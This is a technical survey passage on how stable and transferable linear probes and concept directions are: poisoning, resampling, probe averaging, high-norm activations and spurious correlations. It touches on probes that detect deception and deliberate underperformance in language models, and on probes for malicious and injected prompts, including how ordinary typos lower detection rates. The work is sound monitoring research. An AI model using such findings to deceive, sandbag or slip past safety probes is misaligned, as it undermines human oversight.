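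*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how many training labels an attacker would have to change to alter the prediction for one chosen input. It proves that computing this number exactly is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known, and it offers approximations. The attacker can change labels but not activations.

In image models, a concept direction taken from a classifier is usually called a concept activation vector. Its training images can contain many errors even when nobody adds them on purpose. *Hide and Seek* (2026) found wrongly labelled positive examples for several concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. The errors showed up because some images projected poorly onto their concept's vector. The same check is easy to run on a probe's training data, but it may miss a mislabelled example with a large norm,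 because that example can pull the vector towards itself.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) is unusual in reporting both accuracy and angle. Its method, CARE, splits a concept into one direction shared by several environments (sources of data) and a separate direction for each. The experiment flipped 2% to 50% of the environment labels for a grammar task and left the concept labels and activations unchanged. On Ministral-3B, accuracy was 77.6% with clean labels and between 72.4% and 77.4% with flipped ones. At 50%, however, the shared direction had turned about 30 degrees from its clean counterpart (a cosine of 0.868), and the environment-specific directions had changed almost completely, with an average similarity of only 0.243.

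## Resampling studies: how far directions move and what averaging probes achieves

Resampling measures how far a probe's direction moves when the probe is refit on different samples of the same data. Unlike deliberate corruption, it doesn't require the researcher to choose the bad examples. Averaging the directions from the refits is a possible remedy for this movement. None of the resampling studies below varied the norms, so their results apply to high-norm examples only by analogy, but the calculations on the worked example apply directly.

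### How quickly the variance falls

A concept activation vector usually comes from a classifier that separates a small set of concept examples, such as pictures of stripes, from $N$ random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) keep the concept examples fixed, redraw the random ones, and add up the variances of the vector's coordinates. For unit vectors, this total variance equals one minus the expected cosine between two independent fits, so a total variance of 0.1 corresponds to a directional stability of 0.9.

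They prove that the variance of a ridge-penalised logistic vector falls roughly as $1/N$. The proof assumes that the fit settles down to a limit as $N$ grows and that the random activations have light tails:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x\|^2 e^{2 w \cdot x}\right] < \infty \quad \text{for every } w.$$

Gaussian activations and activations with any upper limit on their size meet this condition. Activations with Student's t, log-normal or even exponential tails violate it. Wenkmann and Garreau argue that network activations are typically bounded, so the condition should hold in practice. But a bound doesn't help much when $N$ is small. If one activation in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the rest, a sample of 100 contains none of these long activations about 90% of the time, and vectors fitted to the few samples that do contain one may be very different from the others.

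The difference in means needs only a finite covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the random examples, and its variance is then exactly $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Long activations still increase $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. With activations centred near zero, the mixture just described has about 11 times the variance of the ordinary activations alone, so an equally stable vector requires about 11 times as many examples.

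Wenkmann and Garreau tested the $1/N$ rule on image, text, tabular and image-text models. They fitted 50 vectors for each $N$ from 10 to 300, repeated the whole procedure ten times, and then fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$. The table gives the values of those curves for one layer of the image classifier ResNet50.

| Method | Variance at $N = 10$ | Variance at $N = 300$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
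| Difference in means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

If variance fell as $1/N$, it would drop 30-fold. The difference in means comes fairly close to this, while the support vector machine retains a large amount of variance that more data barely reduces. This may be partly because its training procedure is random. On the tabular data, a stronger ridge penalty lowered the variance of the logistic vectors, and rescaling the activations changed the amount of variance but not the downward trend. Changing the random seed of the fit made almost no difference. For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference in means with as many random examples as the budget allows.

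Their main protocol cannot reveal an outlier among the concept examples, because every refit uses the same ones. If class A in the worked example, with its one long activation at (0, 300), is the fixed concept set and class B supplies the random examples, then as class B grows, the variance falls towards zero and the vectors converge on a direction 37 degrees off the true axis. In a separate test, Wenkmann and Garreau also redrew the concept examples and found that larger concept sets gave more stable vectors.

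### Stable vectors and unstable scores

Researchers often use a concept activation vector to compute a TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score. For the class "zebra" and the concept "striped", the score is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the vector makes the classifier favour "zebra" more. Each image counts as 1 if the effect is positive and 0 otherwise. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this score often stops falling even while the vector itself keeps getting more stable. Images with an effect close to zero keep switching between 1 and 0, however small the remaining error in the vector. They therefore recommend training several vectors, each on a share of the random examples, and averaging the resulting scores.

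Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with that advice. They fit one vector on all the data and replace each 0-or-1 vote by

$$\Phi\left(\kappa\, \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $S_i$ is the effect for input $i$, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that effect across refits, $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\kappa$ sets the sharpness. An effect near zero now counts as about one half. Under a Gaussian model, they prove that a suitable $\kappa$ reproduces the expected value of the averaged score with no more variance.

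A resampling experiment on bird photographs used ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the vector for each setting. The variance of the vectors fell approximately as $1/N$, where $N$ is the sample size, as in the earlier work. But for some of the smoothed scores, the error against one reference direction rose slightly as $N$ grew. That reference gave every species equal weight, while the fitted vectors pooled all the photographs and so partly reflected which species tend to have the attribute. More data reduced the random error but did not remove this systematic difference. A few activations with very large norms can cause the same kind of error, which also persists as $N$ grows.

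### Averaging a thousand probes

The best-known method that averages probes is Gaussian Concept Subspace, which Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" or "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions. They then trained 1,000 logistic probes, each on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives drawn with replacement. The mean and variance of each weight across the probes define a Gaussian distribution of directions, from which they sample new directions within one standard deviation of the mean.

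In Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, two trained probes for the same concept typically had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Directions sampled from the Gaussian had cosine similarities above 0.93 with each other and 0.88 to 0.93 with the trained probes.

The higher agreement among sampled directions follows from how narrowly the method samples them. Restricting a Gaussian coordinate to within one standard deviation of its average leaves only 29% of its variance. If the trained probes have unit length and an average cosine of 0.85, the signal accounts for 0.85 of their squared length and the noise for 0.15. The cosine between two sampled directions should then be about

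$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.29 \times 0.15} \approx 0.95,$$

and the cosine between a sampled direction and a trained one about 0.90. Both figures fit the reported ranges. The same gain would appear if all 1,000 probes shared an error.

Zhao and colleagues report that the sampled directions classified as accurately as the trained probes, or slightly better. The comparison favours the sampled directions, because they tested each trained probe only on the 8,000 descriptions it had not been trained on, but tested the sampled directions on all 10,000, including every description used to train the probes from which those directions were derived.

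The steering test includes a more useful comparison, with a single probe trained on all the data. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for angry film reviews, steered it towards joy at nine strengths, and had GPT-4o rate the results. The highest average joyfulness was 3.02 for the single probe, 2.98 for the average of the sampled directions and 1.80 for the difference in means. At the strengths that produced these scores, the averaged direction gave somewhat more fluent text than the single probe. So averaging 1,000 small fits worked about as well as one large fit, but took much more computation.

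### Accuracy, stability and cost side by side

Gao and colleagues compared this method with four others on the same data. They measured accuracy on six language models and six datasets, over five random splits. They measured stability on all six datasets but only three of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-7B. To do this, they refitted every probe 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the data each time, and averaged the absolute cosine between pairs of directions. xRFM is a nonlinear predictor from which a direction can be extracted.

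| Method | Accuracy at the best layer | Accuracy averaged over layers | Median stability, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 82.7% | 74.7% | 0.99 |
| Averaged probes (Gaussian Concept Subspace) | 84.89% | 78.5% | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, tuned ridge penalty | 86.64% | 81.9% | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression, fixed ridge penalty | 83.6% | 78.3% | 0.81 |
| xRFM | 86.37% | 81.9% | 0.70 |

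Among the linear methods, the tuned probe was the most accurate but ranked third for stability. Tuning a single probe's penalty improved accuracy more than averaging did. However, Gao and colleagues refitted the tuned and fixed-penalty probes on the training and validation data together, which gave them an advantage over the averaged probes and xRFM, which were not refitted this way. Averaging still beat the single fixed-penalty probe on both accuracy and stability.

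The tuning procedure partly explains why the tuned probe is more stable than the fixed one. It tries 100 penalties, from 10,000 times the fixed penalty down to a hundredth of it, and breaks ties in validation accuracy by keeping the strongest. Strong penalties bring the direction close to the difference in means on standardised activations, which varies little between samples but can still be shifted by high-norm examples. The extra stability therefore isn't evidence that the tuned probe is protected against those examples.

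Gao and colleagues also had a language model rate film reviews steered with two of the directions. On a scale from 1 to 10, the intended sentiment scored 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with the averaged probes and 2.88 with the tuned probe, across 160 cases in which every output was valid. The averaged probes gave a more stable direction than the tuned probe but had a weaker effect on sentiment.

The difference in means and the fixed-penalty probe were the quickest to train, followed by the tuned probe, then the averaged probes and xRFM. The number of fits helps explain this order. A difference in means takes one pass through the data, and a fixed penalty needs one fit. Tuning needs 100 fits and a final refit, though each fit starts from the previous solution, so it converges quickly. The original version of Gaussian Concept Subspace needs 1,000 fits for each concept and layer. Wenkmann and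 Garreau cite a measurement in which the difference in means was about 46 times as fast as logistic regression.

### What averaging leaves in place

Let $w^*$ be the correct weights. A fit on sample $b$ gives

$$w_b = w^* + \beta + \varepsilon_b,$$

where $\beta$ is an error common to all the fits and $\varepsilon_b$ varies from fit to fit with mean zero. The average of $B$ fits has the error

$$\beta + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \varepsilon_b.$$

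If the $\varepsilon_b$ have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the second term is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right).$$

Averaging more fits reduces only the term containing $B$. When all the samples come from one dataset, the fits are correlated because they share examples, and the dataset's sampling error remains no matter how many fits are averaged. The shared error $\beta$ also remains.

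A bootstrap sample has as many examples as the original data, drawn with replacement, so it can contain an example several times or not at all. In the worked example, class A has 99 ordinary examples and one at (0, 300). If each class is resampled separately, the number of copies $K$ of the long example follows a binomial distribution with mean 1. Ignoring the noise in the ordinary examples, the difference in means is

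$$(4 - 0.02K,\ 3K).$$

| Copies of the long example | Share of bootstrap samples | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0° |
| 1 | 37% | 37° |
| 2 | 18% | 57° |
| 3 or more | 8% | 66° or more |

The average of these vectors is (3.98, 3.0), the same as the original difference in means, so averaging leaves the tilt at 37 degrees. Scaling each vector to unit length before averaging reduces the tilt slightly, to 30 degrees, because samples with several copies no longer count more. Taking the median of each coordinate also gives a tilt of 37 degrees, because 37% of samples have no copies and 74% have at most one, which makes the median number of copies one.

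Smaller samples change the result. If each subsample takes 20 examples from each class without replacement, only a fifth of the subsamples contain the long example. Those have a tilt of 75 degrees, but they are too few to have much effect on the median.

| Samples | Mean of the vectors | Mean of the unit vectors | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size bootstraps | 37° | 30° | 37° |
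| Subsamples of 80 per class | 37° | 35° | 43° |
| Subsamples of 20 per class | 37° | 13° | about 1° |

Taking the median over subsamples of 80 examples is worse than not resampling, because most subsamples contain the large-norm example and give it a weight of 1/80 instead of 1/100.

The counts are similar for a logistic probe when the long example lies far on the wrong side, at (−500, 0). The example appears in 63% of full-size bootstraps and reverses the direction in each of them, so the mean and median directions both point the wrong way. With subsamples of 20, it reverses only a fifth of the fits, and the mean and median both point the right way.

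The median works only if more than half of the subsamples contain no long examples. If the class has one long example, each subsample must contain less than half of the class. If ten of 100 examples are long, each subsample can contain at most six examples. Median of means, which splits the data into separate blocks, has the same limit. Fits on so few examples are also very noisy. In the heavily penalised Gaussian model described earlier, a probe fitted on 40 examples with 4,096 coordinates has a cosine of about 0.08 with the true direction, so a usable median would need many subsamples. If a few long activations are the only concern, trimming them by norm and fitting once takes much less computation.

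### Why a high stability score can mislead

The overlap between two 80% subsets inflates their cosine, as noted earlier. If the labels are unrelated to the activations and each subset keeps a share $q$ of the examples, the expected cosine between the two differences in means is about $q$. Differences in means computed from such labels would therefore have a cosine of about 0.8 in the test that Gao and colleagues used. The cosine would be about 0.17 in the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, who trained each probe on a fifth of the data. The cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 that Zhao and colleagues found are thus stronger evidence of a repeatable direction than the same values would be after dropping 20% of the examples, though trained probes may have a slightly different baseline.

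For a difference in means with many coordinates and fairly equal norms, the stability $S$ from such subsets can be converted into the expected cosine $R$ between fits on two separate datasets of the original size:

$$R = \frac{S - q}{S\,(1 - q)}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, a stability of 0.99 corresponds to 0.96, 0.95 to 0.79, and 0.90 to 0.56. The formula fails for methods that respond less smoothly to their data, such as xRFM, whose value of 0.70 is below the formula's predicted minimum.

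A single long example can raise or lower a method's stability score. Two random 80% subsets both contain the example 64% of the time, exactly one does 32% of the time, and neither does 4% of the time. Suppose the example is long enough to determine every fit that includes it. The two directions then agree almost perfectly when both subsets contain it. If their cosine is near zero when only one subset does, the average cosine is about 0.64 plus a small contribution from the 4%. The long example then raises the score to 0.66 for a method with a stability of 0.5 on ordinary data, and lowers it to 0.68 for a method with a stability of 0.9.

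In the worked example, the difference in means has a stability of 0.91 with the single long activation, which many readers would find reassuring. With ten long activations at the same point, the direction is 83 degrees off, yet the stability is above 0.99 because every subset contains about eight of them and so every fit has the same error.

The effect can be larger in high dimensions. With 100 examples per class, 4,096 coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1, and class means 4 apart, the difference in means has a stability of 0.83 and a cosine of 0.40 with the true direction. Replacing ten examples in one class with activations ten times as long as usual, all pointing the same way at right angles to the true direction, raises the stability above 0.99 but lowers the cosine to 0.06.

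These calculations help interpret the 0.99 that Gao and colleagues found for the difference in means. One dominant example would probably have produced a lower value, so single examples are unlikely to have determined many of those directions. A cluster of similar long activations or an outlier dimension that dominates every fit could still have gone unnoticed. The directions in that comparison were in raw coordinates, except for those from xRFM.

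Taking the absolute value of the cosine also hides reversed directions. If the long example is at (−500, 0), the difference in means is reversed in subsets that contain it and correct in the others. The average absolute cosine is 1.00, but the average signed cosine is 0.36. For a probe with labelled classes, the sign is meaningful, and a reversed direction would steer the model the wrong way, so the signed cosine is the one to report.

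### Disjoint halves and refits without the largest norms

A better test splits the data in half at random many times and fits a direction on each half. A single long example can then affect only one of the two directions in each split. In the worked example, the direction from the half that contains it tilts by 57 degrees and the other tilts by almost nothing, so the cosine between them is about 0.55. Without the long example, the cosine would be above 0.99. Twenty splits require 40 fits, compared with 20 for the version that drops 20% of the data.

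Each half has less data than the final probe, so the cosine $R_{1/2}$ between halves is a pessimistic estimate. For a difference in means with fairly equal norms, the expected cosine between two datasets of the full size is

$$R = \frac{2 R_{1/2}}{1 + R_{1/2}},$$

the Spearman–Brown formula that psychologists use for tests split into two parts. A cosine of 0.70 between halves becomes 0.82.

The halves should also share no near-duplicates. On a dataset of factual statements, Gao and colleagues found that the tuned probe's accuracy lead over xRFM shrank from 1.94 percentage points when they split the statements at random to 0.01 points when they kept all statements about the same subject together. For a stability test, the equivalent precaution is to put all examples from one document, template or topic in the same half.

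Comparing directions fitted on disjoint halves does not reveal a cluster of long activations, because each half gets its share of them. Removing the activations with the largest norms from each half and refitting can reveal one. In the case with 4,096 coordinates and ten long activations, this lowers the average cosine between halves from about 0.95 to 0.08, because the long activations were almost all that the two directions had in common. The earlier precautions about the size of the cut and a random baseline apply here too. If the halves agree about as well after the cut and the direction has hardly moved, the long activations were not responsible for the agreement.

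## Tests on new data: do the repaired directions transfer?

A direction that hardly changes when a researcher drops the activations with the largest norms may still fail on a different dataset. Limiting large norms may also help with transfer, because an activation's norm often depends on token position, prompt format and text length, which change from one dataset to the next.

This could happen with mean pooling. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has an entry of 2,622, which adds about 524 to the average over a 5-token text but only about 5 over a 500-token text. Suppose 5% of the positive examples have 5 tokens and all other examples have 500. The short texts then add about 26 to the difference in means in that coordinate. If the part of the difference that reflects the concept has length 5, moving an activation from one class to the other raises its score by 25. Shortening a new text from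 500 tokens to 20 raises its score by about 3,300, so the probe would rank new texts almost entirely by length. AUROC on the original source would look normal because nearly all of its texts are equally long. Trimming the short texts or leaving out the first token would prevent the problem.

Repaired directions may not transfer much better, because probes often fail for reasons unrelated to unusual examples. Even when all training examples have equal norms, a probe can learn a spurious feature that most of them share, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts.

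### Deep feature reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that rely on spurious features. One task, on the Waterbirds dataset, was to classify pictured birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

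The network had learned to recognise the birds anyway. One version trained without any mismatched images had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on images with a plain grey background. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the last layer gave too much weight to the background, and they replaced only that layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

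1. Train the network as usual and freeze everything before the last layer.
2. From separate validation data, keep every example in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
3. Standardise the activations and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

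The new last layer is a linear probe, so the results apply to probes fairly directly. The other datasets cover hair colour in photographs (CelebA), logical relations between sentences (MultiNLI) and toxic comments (CivilComments).

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, reweighted | Average, ordinary training | Average, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
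| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The method lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. It roughly matched a version of distributionally robust optimisation that requires group labels for all the training data.

Most of the gain came from balancing the groups. On CelebA, a single balanced fit reached a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and averaging three fits raised it to 88.6%, so averaging accounts for three or four points of a gain of about 41. The penalty also mattered, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% without it.

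Kirichenko and colleagues stress that they balance the groups by dropping examples from the larger ones, and that sampling the rare groups more often does not work as well. This agrees with the earlier theory for separable data. The Waterbirds data are probably separable, since the fit has about 500 examples and 2,048 coordinates.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of norms, because every fit used standardised activations and none used clipping or trimming by norm. Averaging doesn't protect against a large-norm activation in the smallest group, since all ten fits include every example from that group. Balancing can even increase that example's weight, so protecting rare groups can conflict with limiting the influence of outliers.

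Later work mostly built on the method. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art for group robustness, and uses influence functions to learn a weight for each example. Influence functions take much less computation when only the last layer can change. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Retraining on selected features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

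The main practical obstacle is obtaining balanced data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the retraining step needs a small dataset unaffected by the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up method that avoids this requirement by weighting held-out examples according to their loss.

### Two standard fits when a correlation reverses

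*Do You CARE to Generalize?* compares difference in means with logistic regression when a spurious correlation changes between training and test data. In one task, the probe classifies subjects as singular or plural. The spurious feature is whether the phrase is simple ("The grandfather") or contains a relative clause ("The grandfather that the father visits"). This structure agrees with the label in 95% of the training data and in 95%, 50% or 5% of the test data. In a second task, the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the spurious feature is whether the wording is direct or adversarial.

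All the probes use the last token, and the figures are average accuracies over 20 random seeds.

| Task and model | Fit | 95% agreement | 50% agreement | 5% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, GPT-2, layer 10 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| Grammar, GPT-2, layer 11 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 94.4% | 63.2% | 31.3% |
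| Grammar, Ministral-3B, layer 10 | Difference in means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B, layer 10 | Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |

With the correlation reversed, logistic regression did better than the difference in means in all seven combinations of task, model and layer, by about 10 points on average, but it never reached 50%. A probe that detected only sentence structure would score about 95% with the correlation intact, 50% with it removed and 5% with it reversed. The difference in means scored close to this in the grammar task, so it was detecting almost only sentence structure.

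A short calculation shows why. Let $c$ be the average difference between the two labels when the structure is the same, and $e$ the average difference between the two structures when the label is the same. If the two effects add up and a share $\rho$ of the training examples break the correlation,

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = c + (1 - 2\rho)\, e.$$

With $\rho = 0.05$, the difference in means is $c + 0.9e$. If $e$ is three times as long as $c$ and at right angles to it, this direction is about 70 degrees away from $c$. This happens even if all the activations have the same norm, so clipping, trimming by norm and row normalisation do not correct it.

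Other robust methods could move the direction slightly further from the concept. The 5% of examples that break the correlation are often the farthest from their class mean and can have the highest losses, so these methods may drop them. Dropping them all leaves the direction $c + e$. Balancing the groups sets $\rho$ to 0.5 and leaves only $c$.

The paper also tested three methods that use labels for the spurious feature to look for one stable direction. When the correlation was reversed, they scored between 13.2% and 22.3% in layer 10 of GPT-2, about the same as logistic regression. The direction shared by all environments in CARE, the paper's own method, scored between 44.5% and 84.5% across the seven reversed settings.

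The gap between the two standard fits was smaller in other tests. On toxic statements, where the training data mostly concerned LGBTQ people and the test data mostly other groups, logistic regression was ahead by 3 to 8 points. On a separate dataset of 400 safe and unsafe prompts, logistic regression scored 65.7% for Gemma-2B and the difference in means scored 65.2%.

Steering gave nearly the opposite ranking. In layer 10 of GPT-2, on the reversed data, steering with the difference in means made the original verb form 0.31 times as likely as the alternative, while with the logistic direction it remained 27.8 times as likely. A direction can therefore transfer badly as a classifier but still strongly change the model's behaviour. The paper varied correlations but not norms, so all these comparisons apply to high-norm examples only by analogy.

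### Failures without extreme norms

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a logistic probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is honest or deceptive. They averaged the activations over the model's response, which excludes the prompt's first token, and standardised every coordinate. These steps should remove most of the extreme norms found in Llama models, but the probe still transferred poorly to two of three new datasets.

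| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-playing | AUROC, trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, when asked to confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column used only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, so those components contained the necessary information. Yoo and Skapars then used labelled test-domain data to select 8 to 15 components, but fitted the weights on the role-playing data. This raised the AUROC to about 0.93 on the first dataset and 0.83 on the third. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. Yoo and Skapars attribute the failure to surface features of the training scenarios.

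Choosing components with the test labels gives an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice. A language model also chose components by reading descriptions of them, without any data from the test domains. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the first dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the third. The study covers one model and one training dataset.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction that separates correct programs from incorrect ones. They explain that the difference in means retains every property that differs systematically between the classes, including code length and style. With one common setup, directions fitted and tested on the benchmark BigCodeBench picked the correct program out of four between 71% and 77% of the time, depending on the model. Directions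 fitted on tasks written by a language model did so only 16% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Transfer was much better on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. For two models, a direction from a third dataset beat the direction from HumanEval itself, by 79.1% to 74.5% and by 71.0% to 65.4%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to remove incidental differences from the training data by making pairs of programs that differed only in a small edit that introduced a bug. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated such pairs accurately but did not transfer to choosing among the benchmark's own candidate programs. Cleaner training pairs are therefore not always enough to make a direction transfer, perhaps because the model represents a small bug differently from a badly chosen algorithm.

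There may also be few extreme examples to remove. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that the norms of the activation differences have a roughly bell-shaped distribution in every dataset it examined. The datasets where steering was less reliable stood out instead in the ratio of each difference's norm to the norm of the average difference. This ratio is 1 if all the differences are equal and grows as they point in more varied directions. For many equally long differences with an average cosine of 0.25, it is about 2, and clipping would not make them point in more similar directions.

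### Twenty-nine held-out datasets

Testing on only one or two new datasets can mislead. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) collected 29 datasets of benign and malicious prompts, 168,440 examples in all. They trained a probe on 28 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The probes classified more than 99% of examples correctly on random splits of the combined data, but the linear probe at the last user token averaged 77.5% accuracy on held-out datasets, weighted by dataset size. Its accuracy varied greatly between datasets.

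| Held-out dataset | Contents | Last token | Average of last 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | attacks through tool calls | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| Alpaca | benign instructions | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| SafeGuard | benign and malicious | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| LLMail | attacks by email | 79.0% | 38.4% |
| OpenOrca | benign reasoning tasks | 60.9% | 85.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 43.0% | 65.5% |
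| AgentDojo | agent tasks, 99% malicious | 21.7% | 53.2% |
| xLAM | benign tool requests | 7.3% | 22.2% |
| APIGen-MT | benign tool conversations | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The probe would seem excellent if tested only on Alpaca and SafeGuard, but useless if tested only on AgentDojo and xLAM. Which of the two ways of reading the tokens works better also depends on the dataset.

A probe that classified tool-calling text as malicious would get InjecAgent right and both xLAM and APIGen-MT wrong. It would be relying on a spurious feature of the kind described above. But this doesn't explain the low score on AgentDojo, so there is probably more than one cause.

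David and colleagues also report a failure in which the norm barely changed. They added ordinary typing errors to each prompt, averaging about three character edits. A typing error turned the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees but left its norm almost unchanged. At a threshold where 1% of benign prompts raised an alarm, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

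Another of their experiments gives some support to the argument about token position and format. They appended the same 30 or so tokens to every prompt and read the activation at the end, so the final tokens no longer differed between datasets. Average accuracy on held-out datasets rose from 77.5% to 81.5%. The added text changes the activations' directions as well as any differences in norm, so it isn't clear how much of the gain, if any, comes from norms.

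### When the direction is right but the threshold is wrong

A probe with a correct direction can still misclassify new data if the typical norm changes. Suppose projections onto the direction average 6 for negative examples and 10 for positive ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so the best threshold is 8. Both averages are well above zero because activations often share a large mean.

| Norms in the new dataset | Negative average | Positive average | False alarms | Positives detected |
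|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 6 | 10 | 2% | 98% |
| 30% larger | 7.8 | 13 | 44% | nearly 100% |
| 30% smaller | 4.2 | 7 | nearly 0% | 8% |

The AUROC is 0.998 in all three cases, because multiplying every activation by the same number does not change the order of the probe's scores. If the norms change by a factor $\kappa$, the probe computes $\kappa\, w \cdot x + b$, and the offset would have to become $\kappa b$ to give the same predictions. Subtracting the training mean from the activations does not prevent the error, because that mean would also have to scale by $\kappa$.

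Row normalisation in both training and testing removes this error. Norm clipping removes it only for activations that exceed the clipping threshold in both datasets. Robust losses and trimming affect only the fit, so they don't correct the scale of new activations.

A researcher can also reset the threshold on new data. For a fixed false-alarm rate, this requires only benign examples. Subtracting the new dataset's own mean is riskier. Of the 29 datasets that David and colleagues used, 22 contain only one class. Centring such a dataset could put the threshold in the middle of that class and misclassify about half of it.

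David and colleagues attribute the collapse on datasets such as APIGen-MT to an extreme shift in the scale of the scores, but they do not trace it to norms. Their other results suggest that thresholds are only part of the problem. On each of the seven datasets that contain both classes, they reset the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate. The linear probe still detected only 38.9% of malicious prompts on average, with rates from 0.5% on AgentDojo to 93.5% on SafeGuard.

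Accuracy alone can sometimes rule out a threshold error as the explanation for a poor result. If positive examples are at least as likely as negative ones to exceed any given threshold, accuracy on classes of equal size cannot fall below 50%. The 6% accuracy on the grammar task therefore means that the direction was wrong. When accuracy is above 50%, reporting AUROC alongside accuracy at the original threshold helps to distinguish a wrong direction from a wrong threshold.

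### No direct comparison of the remedies

None of these studies fits a clipped, trimmed or robust-loss probe on one dataset and compares it with an ordinary probe on another. The closest is *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which concerns a different operation. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - m),$$

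where $m$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, whitening with a pseudo-inverse typically gives every training activation the same norm, because they all have the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean. An improvement from whitening could therefore come from the equal norms, from the reduced influence of high-variance directions, or from both.

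For each held-out dataset, a direct test would compare an ordinary probe with versions that use clipping, trimming by norm, random trimming or group balancing. This would take little extra work for anyone who has already saved activations from many datasets. The comparison has to be within each dataset because accuracy varied between the 29 datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. Even the average over all 29 has a standard error of about 5 points, which could easily hide a small gain.

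The test should also cover all prompt tokens in a Llama or Qwen model. The last-token norms that Aparin and Gaintseva measured in these models are so even that finding no improvement on last tokens would be weak evidence against clipping.
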